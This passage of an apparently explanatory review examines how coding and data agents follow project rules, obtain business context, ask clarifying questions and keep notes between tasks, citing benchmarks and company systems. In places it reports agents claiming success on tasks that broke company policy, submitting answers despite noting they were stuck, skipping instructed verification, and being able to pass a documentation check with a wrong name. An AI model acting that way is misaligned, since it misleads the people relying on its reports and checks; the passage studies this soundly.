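Rules might also get lost in a long session, through compaction or because newer text outweighs them. SWE-CC contains some indirect evidence against this. Agents normally write commit messages near the end of a task, well after reading the rules, yet with the local file they followed 87% to 90% of the commit conventions. If forgetting were the main cause of violations, they should have followed far fewer. However, an agent could have reopened the file before committing, and these were single bug fixes rather than sessions lasting many hours. None of these experiments tested the same rule at different points in a session.

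Unclear wording seems to make little difference to compliance. SWE-CC's approximate checks cover rules whose documentation leaves some room for interpretation. With the local file, average compliance was 66.9% on the exact checks and 65.7% on all checks. These results don't show whether agents struggle to tell *when* a rule applies. An agent given the rule "Never retry a refund", for instance, might not know whether it covers a payment that the shop cancels before the money moves.

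Another possibility is that training rewards models for passing tests, so they learn to treat everything else as optional. That would explain the missing AI disclosures, which no functional test would catch. But agents followed most rules about commit messages once they had them, and functional tests don't check those either. Testing this explanation would require models that differ only in what their training rewarded, and none of these studies had them.

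The experiments with redefined symbols suggested that strong habits would override written rules. The good results on SWE-CC's commit messages don't fit that well, because some of the commit conventions, like Django's, go against common practice. Rules about the form of something the agent is about to write may be easier to follow than rules that require an extra step or a search for related cases. This would explain both those results and the poor ones on SWE-Gate's broader repairs. It doesn't explain the results on SWE-CC's documentation rules. Many of these are also about form, but compliance was 62.2% with links and 62.6% with the local file in OpenHands.

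### Turning rules into automatic checks

A team can also write a rule as a program that checks every change. If a change fails, the harness adds the error to the agent's context window, so the agent has something specific to fix.

*Constrain the Agent, Not the User* (Nadeau, 2026) describes both approaches in one project, an emulator for an old games console. Nadeau told the agent to test each of its theories about some obscure machine code in a debugger. It skipped this in a few places, and Nadeau later found mistakes in its explanations. For the sound and graphics chips, the agent could compare each new piece of code with a trusted older emulator, and it needed very little supervision. Nadeau concludes that models often sidestep constraints in prompts and that enforcement by the harness works better. This is one engineer's experience with two quite different jobs, so it isn't a controlled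 comparison.

At the shop, the check could be a test in which a stand-in for the payment company pays the refund and then sends no answer. The test fails if the program sends a second request. It would have caught the original mistake whether the agent used the shared retry code or wrote its own. A simpler check that only searched the refund function for the shared code would have missed one the agent wrote itself.

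*ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that writes such checks from an instruction file. A language model turns each instruction into a short Python program, tries it out and revises it if it seems to raise false alarms. Developers can edit the checks or switch them off, and running them doesn't require a language model. For architectural rules that require judgement, the tool produces criteria for a reviewer instead.

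Some systems enforce rules while the model is still writing. A language model produces code one token at a time, so the system can discard a continuation as soon as it breaks a formal rule. *SemanticForge* (2025) reports that this removed 89% of type errors, such as using text where the program needs a number, and took only 6% longer. That is a much larger effect than any written rule had in SWE-CC or SWE-Gate. But type errors are unusually easy to define, so the result may not carry over to rules like the shop's.

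Strict enforcement can also lead a model to write the wrong code. *AdapTrack* (2025) gives the example of a function, `matrix_rank`, that has been renamed `linalg.matrix_rank`. If the system blocks the old name, the model may use a different permitted function instead of the renamed one. The code then follows the rule but does something else.

Many rules are hard to check. Voria and colleagues found 8,726 explicit instructions that told the agent to do something concrete, but following about a quarter of them leaves no trace in the files. If the rule is "Run the linter", for example, the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran that tool, which looks for style errors. SWE-CC can check some rules of this kind because it records the agent's commands. The researchers obtained an accepted script for checking 62.9% of the remaining 6,552 instructions. The rate was 72.5% for rules about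 architecture and 48.5% for rules about security.

If the 94 inspected scripts are typical, only about 45% of those 6,552 instructions got a correct check. But a fairly small model wrote the scripts. Claude Opus 5 wrote the SWE-CC checks, and reviewers accepted 87.2% of those sampled. This suggests that stronger models can probably automate more rules, although the two sets of rules were different.

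An agent that can see the check for a rule may pass it without following the rule. Scikit-learn requires contributors to list deprecated functions in its reference documentation. SWE-CC's check tests only whether that list changed, so an agent could pass by adding the wrong name.

The SWE-CC checks graded the agents' work only after each run had finished. They take about a fifth of a second per run, so it would be easy to show agents the results and let them try again. That would show how many of the remaining violations agents can correct once they know which rule they broke.

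Even a perfect check enforces only the rule that somebody wrote, which can go out of date. If the payment company starts to recognise repeated refunds and the finance manager stops resending them by hand, the shop's test will keep rejecting every retry until someone who knows about both changes removes it.

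## What happens when the needed knowledge lies outside the repository?

If the payment company changes its service or the finance manager changes a routine, nothing in the shop's repository changes. An agent that needs this business context has to get it from a person or from other records, such as contracts, support tickets and databases. Researchers have studied this mostly with questions about company data, where they can easily control what the model knows and check its answer.

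### Two sound queries, two answers

Suppose a manager asks the shop's agent how many active customers there were at the end of June. The database has seven customers, each with one order this year.

| Customer | Type | Order date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Retail | 12 June | Paid |
| Ben | Retail | 20 June | Refunded |
| Chloe | Staff | 25 June | Paid |
| Dev | Retail | 3 May | Paid |
| Ema | Retail | 15 April | Paid |
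| Finn | Retail | 10 January | Paid |
| Gus | Retail | 28 April | Paid |

The agent might count everyone who ordered in June. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, that is:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)
FROM orders
WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2026-06-01' AND '2026-06-30';
```

The answer is three (Ana, Ben and Chloe). But the shop's finance department calls customers active if they have placed an order in the last 90 days and not returned it, and it leaves out staff:

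```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT o.customer_id)
FROM orders o JOIN customers c ON c.id = o.customer_id
WHERE o.order_date BETWEEN '2026-04-02' AND '2026-06-30'
  AND o.status <> 'refunded'
  AND c.type <> 'staff';
```

Now the answer is four (Ana, Dev, Ema and Gus), and only Ana is in both counts. Both queries run without error and are reasonable readings of the question. The agent can see from the columns that refunds and staff accounts exist, but not that the finance department excludes them.

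OpenAI has the same problem on a larger scale, with more than 70,000 datasets. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) quotes an employee complaining about having to choose between similar tables: "Some include logged-out users, some don't."

Business rules can also depend on values that a program loads while it runs. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent moving an old system to new code. The agent carried over the rules that the old code stated as explicit checks, but it missed a rule that stops users from deleting certain consumption codes, some of which the system reads from its database at startup. The check that used the missing value was in the code, so a more careful reader would have known to look for that value.

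### Company questions with and without expert notes

*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,066 questions that employees of one company asked about its data. Experts wrote the correct query for each question, short notes on the business rules it depends on, and a longer document that contains those rules among other material. About 96% of the questions need knowledge that is in neither the question nor the database's list of tables and columns.

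The researchers always gave the systems that list and varied whether they also provided the document or the notes. They counted an answer as correct if its query returned the same data as the experts' query.

| Who answered | Questions | Question only | With the document | With the expert notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All 1,066 | 6.8% | 15.9% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | All 1,066 | 4.8% | 11.2% | 16.7% |
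| Claude Opus 4.6 | All 1,066 | 5.9% | 13.3% | 15.5% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sample of 212 | 6.1% | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| Human experts | Same 212 | 33.5% | 46.2% | 84.0% |

Even the experts got two-thirds of the questions wrong without the notes, so much of the difficulty is missing information. When given the notes, the experts got 84% right, while Claude Code got 20%. Both had the same information, so that gap comes from how they used it.

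The models probably struggle more with turning a rule into the right conditions in a query than with the length of the documents. Of 982 wrong answers by Qwen 3.6 Max, 54.6% had a wrong filter, such as a missing condition or one on the wrong column. Forgetting to exclude the shop's staff would be such an error. Another 14.4% covered the wrong period, department or other part of the data. Liao and colleagues partly blame the length of the documents, but they average only 3,600 to 5,300 tokens, depending on the department, which is a tiny part of a modern context window.

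The scores may still understate what the systems can do. The correct queries are long, averaging 389 tokens. The eight systems averaged almost zero on the finance questions, a third of the total, whatever information they had. An answer with one harmless extra column probably counted as wrong, whereas OpenAI's tests of its data agent allow such columns. The experts may also have known the company's usual report formats. The models date from early 2026, so newer ones would probably do better.

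### Purchasing rules in the prompt

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) tested whether agents could run parts of a fictional company in Odoo, a program that many businesses use to manage sales, stock, purchasing and staff. The agents had a login, a command line and, in the prompt, the company's policies. In one task, the agent had to supply one customer with 40 office chairs within a week for at most $12,000, and another with 30 chairs within ten days for at most $9,000. It had to keep a gross margin of at least 25% and could not raise the list price. Afterwards, a program compared the database with the correct result.

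Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80% on ten easy scenarios, such as choosing the cheapest supplier. Performance broke down once a task involved at least five decisions and five constraints. The researchers acknowledge that people would also find many of these tasks hard without a computer.

The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One policy allowed orders only from American vendors. The database recorded each vendor's country, but the agent wrote code that looked for words such as "American" or "Northern" in the vendor's name. In another task, the agent had to scrap circuit boards with condensation damage. It assumed they were in a fridge, found no fridge in the system, and concluded that someone had already thrown them away. In a third task, it split up an employee's holiday although the policy required consecutive days.

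The agent almost always reported success. Odoo rejects a badly formed order but accepts a well-formed one that breaks company policy, so the agent got feedback on its code but not on its business decisions. This resembles the refund example, where every test passed. The study shows that an agent can have both the rule and the data and still get the business decision wrong, but with only 20 scenarios and two models from 2025, it can't show how often current agents make such mistakes. *AgenTest* (2026) adds that an agent may follow a business rule in one conversation and break it in another, depending on how the user words the request, so a single successful trial is weak evidence that the agent will keep to a rule.

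### What companies give their agents

OpenAI's data agent answers employees' questions about company data. It draws on experts' descriptions of tables, past queries, Slack, Google Docs and Notion. It also uses facts that Codex has extracted from the code that produces each table. Xu and colleagues consider this code the best guide to what a table means, because it shows, for instance, whether the table covers only OpenAI's own ChatGPT traffic. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*, Codex reads the code behind important tables every day and records who owns each table, what a row stands for and how the table links to others. Some of the business context is therefore in a repository, though not necessarily the one an agent is working on.

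LinkedIn concentrates on procedures. *Context Engineering at LinkedIn* (Prakash, 2026) describes CAPT, a system that gives agents access to hundreds of internal tools and to written workflows called playbooks. According to ZenML's *Contextual Agent Playbooks and Tools* (2026), which summarizes LinkedIn's account, a playbook lists its purpose, required inputs, relevant files and steps. One playbook covers removing leftover code after an experiment on users has ended, which only a few specialists could previously do safely. In another, the agent starts from a customer's complaint, collects the relevant logs and similar past incidents, and writes its findings into the ticket. At the shop, a playbook like that might have led the agent to the support ticket about the weekend of double refunds.

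The third example is Meta's set of short files on its data-processing system. The table compares the three systems, and all the gains in the last column are the companies' own figures.

| Company | What it stores | Who maintains it | Self-reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Table descriptions, past queries, facts from code, internal documents, saved corrections | Experts write descriptions, a daily job updates the facts from code, and users save corrections | With saved corrections, the agent answered one question in 1 minute 22 seconds; without them, it was still working after 22 minutes |
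| LinkedIn | Playbooks and connections to internal tools | Platform teams keep the shared playbooks, and other teams keep their own in their repositories | 70% less time to make a first assessment of a problem; data questions answered three times as fast |
| Meta | 59 short files, and an index of which parts depend on which | Agents check the files every few weeks and repair outdated references | About 40% fewer tool calls on six tasks; guidance that took two days now takes about 30 minutes |

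None of these figures comes from a controlled experiment. OpenAI's comes from a single question, and Meta calls its six-task test preliminary. ZenML points out that LinkedIn's numbers seem to come from particular uses rather than a comparison across its engineers. A summary of Prakash's talk mentions a 20% rise in productivity with "zero loss in reliability", but doesn't explain how LinkedIn measured either.

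More importantly, these are nearly all measures of speed or effort. An agent that quickly gives the wrong number of active customers still counts as saving time. OpenAI tests for correctness by comparing its agent's results with those of human-written queries for important business figures, but it has not published the scores. The best evidence that these systems are useful may be that people use them. By January 2026, more than 1,000 LinkedIn engineers used CAPT regularly, and by June employees had contributed more than 500 workflows.

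*Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025) describes another LinkedIn system, a chatbot that turns employees' questions into database queries. It draws on documentation, code, past queries, company jargon and knowledge that staff contribute. Finding the right data was hard at Uber too. The paper cites a result in which the tables chosen by Uber's internal tool overlapped with the correct ones by only 50%.

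### Asking the client

Some business context isn't recorded anywhere an agent can search, but a person may be able to supply it. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) divides handling missing information into three skills: noticing that something is missing, asking a useful question, and using the answer. When the researchers removed details from SWE-bench problem reports, agents that could ask for them did up to 74% better than agents that could not.

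In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the second and third skills with newer models. They adapted 100 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and questions a language model that plays the client and knows the full requirements. A second model checks the client's answers. The agent must then build the software without further help, and succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test.

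| Model | Could not ask | Asked questions first | Had the full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking the client questions raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate by 43 percentage points. Giving it the full requirements raised the rate by another 26 points, which is roughly what it lost by not asking for needed information or not using the answers well. It failed the remaining 25% of tasks even with the full requirements, so those failures have little to do with access to the client.

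The 6% probably makes asking look more valuable than it is. The tests require the program to start in a particular way and produce output in a particular format, so an agent that couldn't ask may have failed only because it guessed a different format. Also, unlike the simulated client, real clients sometimes don't know the answer.

GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the nine models that could ask questions, at 67%. The researchers separately quizzed each model on what the client wanted, and GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5%. Outright misunderstandings were rare. When the client had fully explained a requirement that was missing from the original request, the models later gave a wrong answer about it in only 2.8% to 6.4% of cases.

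### Noticing that something is missing

Li and colleagues instructed the agents to clear up important details before starting, so their results don't show whether an agent would have thought to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide whether to ask. They took 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks and created three to five gaps in each by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. For example, one database task is to count "quick pit stops" in motor races, but nothing defines "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who answers only questions about the planted gaps.

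The table shows how many tasks the models solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when they had to ask for it. It also shows the share of gaps they asked about.

| Model | Database tasks solved | Database gaps asked about | Coding tasks solved | Coding gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% → 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% → 2.0% | 23.5% |
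| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% → 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% → 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% → 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% → 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% → 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% → 9.4% | 34.6% |

Much of the fall in solved tasks follows from the study's design. The researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and a single unresolved gap is enough to fail one. The chances of resolving each gap multiply, as they do when an agent has to find several files. If an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each of four independent gaps, it has about a 14% chance of resolving all four in one attempt and about a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39.3% of the database tasks, which is close to that 36%. The share of gaps that a model asks about is a better guide to ordinary work, but it was also low. On the coding tasks, no model asked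 about more than 37% of the gaps.

Trinh and colleagues think coding is harder in this respect because models have learned so much about common practice that they fill in missing information with a plausible guess. The shop's agent did this when it added the usual retry.

A model can't always find the gaps before it starts work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it had access to the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. This is a problem for any method that asks all its questions at the beginning, as SWE-Clar does, although in the real Upwork conversations, most requirements added after the start still came up early.

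Asking about everything isn't a solution, because it wastes people's time. The researchers therefore use an F1 score, in which recall is the share of gaps an agent asks about and precision is the share of its questions that concern a gap:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has a recall of 0.8 but a precision of 0.08, which gives an F1 of about 0.15. The models' precision ranged from 0.26 to 0.57. Some of the questions counted as irrelevant may have been sensible, since the simulated colleague dismissed anything outside the planted gaps.

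The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. Training can help, at least in a small model. After the researchers rewarded Qwen3 32B for useful questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones, its questions improved and it solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved performance on coding tasks, and vice versa, though each test had only 30 tasks.

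### When the records are closed, wrong or missing

Even a perfect model could use only the information it has permission to read. OpenAI's data agent can query only the tables that its user may open. If it lacks access, it points this out or uses another dataset that the user may see. Two employees could therefore ask for the number of active customers and get different answers, although the agent lists its assumptions and links to the underlying results. Giving the agent wider access would fix this but expose confidential data. Prakash also names access control as one of the difficulties of running LinkedIn's system at scale.

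Confidentiality limits the research as well. Liao and colleagues had to disguise dates, amounts and the names of departments and banks before publishing their questions. They did not test how systems perform with restricted access. All their data came from one company, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

Records can also be out of date or wrong. Meta believes that outdated context does more harm than none, but gives no measurement. At OpenAI, an employee asked why use of one product feature had dropped in December. The data agent found that a logging fault had begun on 13 November 2025 and made the figures too low. No model, however capable, could have told this fault from a real drop using the usage table alone.

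About 22% of the gaps in HiL-Bench are contradictions, which more reading doesn't always settle. In one example, one requirement is to keep the information in web links about where a visitor came from, and another is to remove it. An agent can notice the conflict, but someone with authority over the product has to decide how to resolve it.

The last case is knowledge that nobody has recorded. If an employee doesn't answer its question, OpenAI's agent makes an assumption and continues. For example, if the employee asks about business growth without giving dates, the agent may use the last seven or 30 days. That does little harm if the employee can see the assumption and correct it. But an assumption about refunds could lead the agent to refund a customer twice before anyone checks.

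Asking also works only if the agent asks the right person. Both SWE-Clar and HiL-Bench provide a single contact who has all the answers. The engineer who wants more reliable refunds may not know that the finance manager resends stuck ones each morning, and could in good faith tell the agent to go ahead with the retry.

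## Can an agent learn a project from task to task by keeping notes?

If the shop's agent asks the finance manager about stuck refunds today, next week's session starts without the answer unless someone has saved it. Patel (2025), who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued that this inability to learn on the job is a main reason companies struggle to get humanlike work out of language models. In his view, people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements with practice.

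Patel compared teaching a model through notes to a saxophone lesson in which each student gets one try. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became, but Patel thought it was the only way users could teach a model. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

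### Did Patel change position?

Patel's forecast changed a lot in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. The main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research is similar because computers can also check many of its results.

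Patel's view of learning on the job had hardly changed eleven days later. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) repeats that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Patel says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor". Patel now seems to expect automated AI research to remove this limit sooner.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagrees about coding. He told Patel in a February 2026 interview that unfamiliarity with the codebase was not a main complaint about Claude Code. He said a new employee may need six months to understand a codebase, but a model can read it into its context window. Patel answered that coding is unusual because the codebase serves as an external memory.

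Amodei's argument applies only to knowledge in the code, so it leaves out the finance manager's routine. Developers in METR's 2025 trial complained that AI lacked tacit knowledge of their projects, although they used much older models. Amodei also described learning within the context window as a weaker and shorter-lived version of what people do on the job.

In a comment on Patel's 2025 essay, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a different objection, that something other than an inability to learn on the job limited models on most useful tasks. Greenblatt thought that in software engineering, models were usually confused or bad at working independently. Agents have since improved at long tasks, so missing knowledge may now explain more of the remaining failures.

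Notes might be enough even if nobody finds a good way to update a model's weights as it works. *When Memories Get Good* argues that long context windows, good summaries and detailed documentation could together function like learning on the job. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field already treats continual learning largely as a problem of managing context. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that context windows are growing 30-fold a year. But Amodei estimates that a million tokens can hold days of human learning, which is still far short of six months.

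### How a note gets from one task to the next

Suppose the shop's agent has just discovered that the payment company ignores identities on refunds.

1. **Writing.** A model reads the record of the session and writes down what seems worth keeping. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Context Bench*, measured how much shorter this makes the text. Full records averaged about 25,600 tokens, and the summaries at the end of them averaged 217. The memory tool Mem0 stored facts of about 12 tokens each.
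2. **Storing.** The harness saves the text outside the model. According to *Claude Code's Source Leaks, OpenAI Exits Video Generation, Gemini Adds Music Generation*, Claude Code has three layers: an index that it always loads, note files that the index points to, and records of old sessions that it can search.
3. **Retrieving.** At the start of a later task or during it, the harness or the agent selects notes. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), the researchers found old session records by comparing descriptions of the old and new tasks. Their shorter notes had no such descriptions, so a model first wrote a plan of four or five sentences and used that as the query. This might help at the shop, where a plan to "retry the refund request" resembles the note more than "make refunds more reliable" does.
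4. **Correcting.** Someone, or another model, has to replace or delete notes that are wrong or no longer needed. Willison (2025) quotes Liz Fong-Jones, who compares an agent to an intern with sticky notes on the desk. A few help, but a hundred confuse the intern, so a colleague has to clear out the irrelevant ones from time to time.

Notes can record events, general facts or procedures. "On 3 March the agent added a retry to refunds and an engineer removed it" is an event. It stays true, but a later agent may wrongly treat it as a rule. "The payment company ignores identities on refunds" is a general fact, which stops being true when the company changes its service. "Test refunds against a stand-in that pays and then doesn't answer" is a procedure, which may stop working when someone renames the test. A fact is easier to check if the note links to the event the agent learned it from.

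The project's commit history is another record of events. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes it from the agent's own record. Commits include decisions the agent had no part in, while the agent's record also includes failed attempts that never became commits. The survey describes a system called Repository Memory, which uses old commits, linked problem reports and summaries of frequently changed code to help an agent find where to make a change.

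### What compaction loses

An agent can lose a finding before writing any note if compaction leaves the finding out of the summary. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes one compaction system. Above a soft limit, the system summarises older messages in the background while the session continues. Above a hard limit, the session waits until the text is short enough. Models sometimes write a summary longer than the original. The system then asks for bullet points at half the target length, and if that fails too, it cuts the text to 512 tokens.

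Patel's 2025 essay gives an example of the refund problem within a single session. Claude Code often reversed an optimisation that it had worked out with Patel before compaction, because the summary did not include the reason for the optimisation.

Repeated compaction makes this worse. If each round has an 80% chance of keeping a particular reason, that reason survives three rounds only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

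Ehrlich and Blackman's system keeps every original message and attaches its identifier to the summary, so nothing is permanently lost. They acknowledge they cannot guarantee the agent will look up the original when it should. An agent that reads a fluent summary may have no reason to suspect something is missing. With Claude Opus 4.6, their coding agent Volt scored higher than Claude Code on OOLONG at every text length from 32,000 to a million tokens. But their company makes Volt, and OOLONG tests reasoning over long texts rather than work on a codebase.

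### Does memory help with the next task?

*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested memory on real project histories. It paired each problem from SWE-bench Verified with earlier pull requests from the same project, and engineers checked how much each pull request would help with the problem. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked through the tasks from those pull requests in order while a memory system took notes. Claude Code then attempted the SWE-bench problem three times using the notes.

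The researchers also had to stop the agent from looking up the answers. With open web access and no memory, it solved 93% of the problems, often by finding the published fix. When they blocked search engines and code-hosting sites, it solved 73%.

The table covers 133 harder problems, which the agent had failed in at least two of three trial runs. Without memory, it solved 35.3% of them in new runs and took 185 steps on average. Gains and losses are in percentage points relative to those new runs. A-Mem writes and organises notes, and "full records" means the complete text of the earlier sessions.

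| Memory | Earlier tasks | Gains | Losses | Net change | Steps | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | Related only | 11.4 | 6.3 | +5.1 | 178 | 6.1 million |
| A-Mem | Related and unrelated | 10.4 | 7.6 | +2.8 | 181 | 6.5 million |
| A-Mem | Longer project history | 13.2 | 6.9 | +6.3 | 184 | 6.5 million |
| Full records | Related only | 12.2 | 8.4 | +3.8 | 142 | 16.3 million |
| Full records | Related and unrelated | 11.2 | 9.2 | +2.0 | 115 | 24.1 million |
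| Full records | Longer project history | 11.8 | 7.5 | +4.3 | 113 | 32.9 million |

Memory helped a little overall. The researchers chose these problems because the agent usually failed them, yet it solved more than a third without memory, so its results clearly vary by chance. Two sets of runs without memory would therefore also show some gains and losses. The net change is a better guide than the separate counts of gains and losses, but the smallest net changes are within the normal variation between runs.

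Chen and colleagues found that memory mostly helped the agent locate and edit the right place within a file. They attribute the losses mainly to agents that reused a note without checking whether it applied to the new task. They also report that unrelated history tends to cause more losses. In the table, losses rise when the history includes unrelated tasks, but they fall again with the longer project history, which also includes tasks from other work. The effect of irrelevant notes therefore seems modest here.

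A-Mem's notes produced slightly larger net gains than the full records with all three histories, whereas the agent should have done clearly worse with notes if Naur is right about documents. The records did save many steps, but the longest ones took about five times as many input tokens as the notes. Their length may also have distracted the agent, so this isn't a clean test of what notes leave out. Since the researchers graded the work with functional tests, the notes may still have missed what an agent needs to respect a design.

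### Choosing the right note

Zhu and colleagues found a similar advantage for short notes, but only when the agent got the right note. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 99 problems, each related to one it had already attempted.

| What the agent could use | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 26.3% | $0.79 |
| Any full records it chose | 26.3% | $0.98 |
| The most relevant full record | 27.3% | $0.77 |
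| Any summaries it chose | 22.2% | $0.91 |
| The most relevant summary | 34.3% | $0.85 |

When the agent chose which summaries to use, it found the relevant one only 36% of the time and solved four fewer problems than with no memory. Chance could explain that difference and part of the eight-problem gain from having the right summary. On the full set of 376 problems, having the right summary raised Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 19.7% to 23.4% and GPT-5.3 Codex's from 22.6% to 23.9%.

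Some of this gain may come from reusing old answers. In at least 113 of the 376 cases, the same pull request resolved both the earlier problem and the new one. Chen and colleagues also warn that histories without strict date limits can include work done after the target task and so reveal its solution.

### What should the agent write down?

In real work, each task starts from the code that the previous one left. *CoReMem* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested four existing forms of memory under this condition, from the full history to short facts. None reduced both the number of steps and the total number of tokens, because each used more tokens for the memory than it saved.

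The researchers then tested which parts of an old session are useful. They divided the record into seven parts, such as commands, test output and reasoning, and removed one part at a time before giving the record to the agent for its next task. The agent needed more steps when the record lacked the commands or the code it had read. Removing the agent's reasoning or the text of its edits added no steps and saved tokens.

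Their own memory therefore consists mainly of places to look and commands to run. A note might point to lines 34 to 58 of a file and give the command for the relevant tests. The median saving in steps was as large with these notes as with full records, although the notes contained only 6% as much text. This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation that full records save steps because they preserve details of the process that summaries tend to omit.

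But a memory designed to save steps won't necessarily prevent mistakes. If the shop's agent had worked out why refunds have no retry, this method would discard the explanation along with the rest of the agent's reasoning. The next agent would find the refund function and its tests sooner, but it could still make the mistake of adding a retry.

Li and colleagues also trained a model to use these notes. It solved 25.7% of the tasks, compared with 21.0% for the untrained model without memory, and used 17% fewer steps and 11% fewer tokens. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the notes from the effect of the training. During training, the model sometimes got a note from the wrong repository, so following notes blindly lowered its reward. Training this way might reduce the kind of harm Chen and colleagues found.

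Stronger models may also use notes better. When Anthropic let its models keep files of notes while playing the card game Slay the Spire, Claude Fable 5's performance improved three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. The test used a game rather than a codebase, though, and the ratio doesn't show how large either improvement was.

### When does a note pay for itself?

Saving a fact is worthwhile only if later tasks need it often enough. *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory* (Dolezal, 2026) gives an example from Dosu, a company that sells such memory. In 107 sessions on Vercel's AI software, agents learned 242 facts, 68 of which came up in more than one ticket. In 59 sessions on 40 tickets, they learned the same fact, that certain packages must be built before running tests.

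The project's instructions already included the build command but didn't explain the error that appears without it. Dosu's saved pages added that explanation, though some pages had incorrect file paths and one made a claim that its citation didn't support. The study did not measure whether the pages improved later work.

Let *w* be the cost of writing a note, *r* the cost of keeping it in the prompt during one later task, *d* the cost of rediscovering the fact, and *p* the probability that a later task needs it. Over *N* later tasks, the note saves *Npd* and costs *w* + *Nr*. It therefore pays for itself when

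*N* > *w* / (*pd* − *r*),

provided that *pd* is greater than *r*. Otherwise it never does.

At Claude Fable 5's launch prices, keeping a 200-token note in the prompt for 50 requests costs about 1.23 cents. Writing the note costs 3.5 cents, of which 1 cent is for the output and 2.5 cents is for rereading a stored session of 25,000 tokens. If rediscovery takes three extra requests in a session with 50,000 stored tokens, rereading costs 15 cents and new text costs perhaps 5 cents, so *d* is 20 cents.

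The harness can also keep only a 20-token line in an index and load the full note when a task needs it. The cost per task is then 0.123 cents plus *p* × 1.23 cents.

| Share of later tasks that need the fact | Tasks to break even, note always loaded | Tasks to break even, note behind an index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 in 20 | Never | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | Never | 55 |

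The last column assumes that the agent opens the note exactly when it needs it, which is optimistic given how often Sonnet 4.5 chose the wrong summary. If an engineer who costs $60 an hour also spends two minutes checking the note, writing and checking it costs about $2.04 instead of 3.5 cents. A note on a fact needed in one task in ten then takes about 116 tasks to pay for itself, even with an index.

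Wrong notes add another cost. If the agent fails 1% of tasks because of a wrong note, and redoing each failed task costs $2, the average cost is 2 cents per task. With that added cost, the note that is needed in one task in ten would never pay for itself.

A note about the refund rule should be valued by the losses it prevents rather than the search time it saves, because an agent that doesn't know the rule may never look for it. If 340 customers again got $50 twice, the shop would lose $17,000. A note that reduced the chance of this by only one in ten thousand per task would be worth $1.70 per task, well over a hundred times what it costs to keep in the prompt. The agent can therefore look up file locations through an index, but a rule that rarely matters and is expensive to break should always be in the prompt, or better still in an automatic test.

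### What would count as having learned a project?

*SWE-Bench-CL* (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025) puts SWE-bench problems in chronological order and proposes ways to measure learning across them. The measures include forward transfer, where earlier tasks help with later ones; backward transfer, where later experience improves performance on earlier tasks; and forgetting, where performance on earlier tasks gets worse. But an agent could show forward transfer just by remembering where the tests are, so a higher score doesn't show that it understands the project better.

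A stricter test is whether experience makes an agent repeat fewer mistakes and judge new tasks better, including tasks whose answers are not in its notes. If agents passed this test, Goedecke's complaint that they can't keep the theories they build would be much weaker.

A fair test would compare the agent with an identical one that has no notes but is allowed as much searching, since *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* warns against mistaking extra search or training for better memory. It should also include a comparison with an agent given notes from a different project. *Memory Transfer Learning* reports that memories carried over between different kinds of coding task consistently improved results, so some of the benefit may come from general programming advice. Some of the new tasks should make an old note no longer applicable, and reviewers should check whether the changes follow the project's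 rules. MemDev-Bench comes closest to such a test, but it relies on functional tests and does not count repeated violations of project rules.

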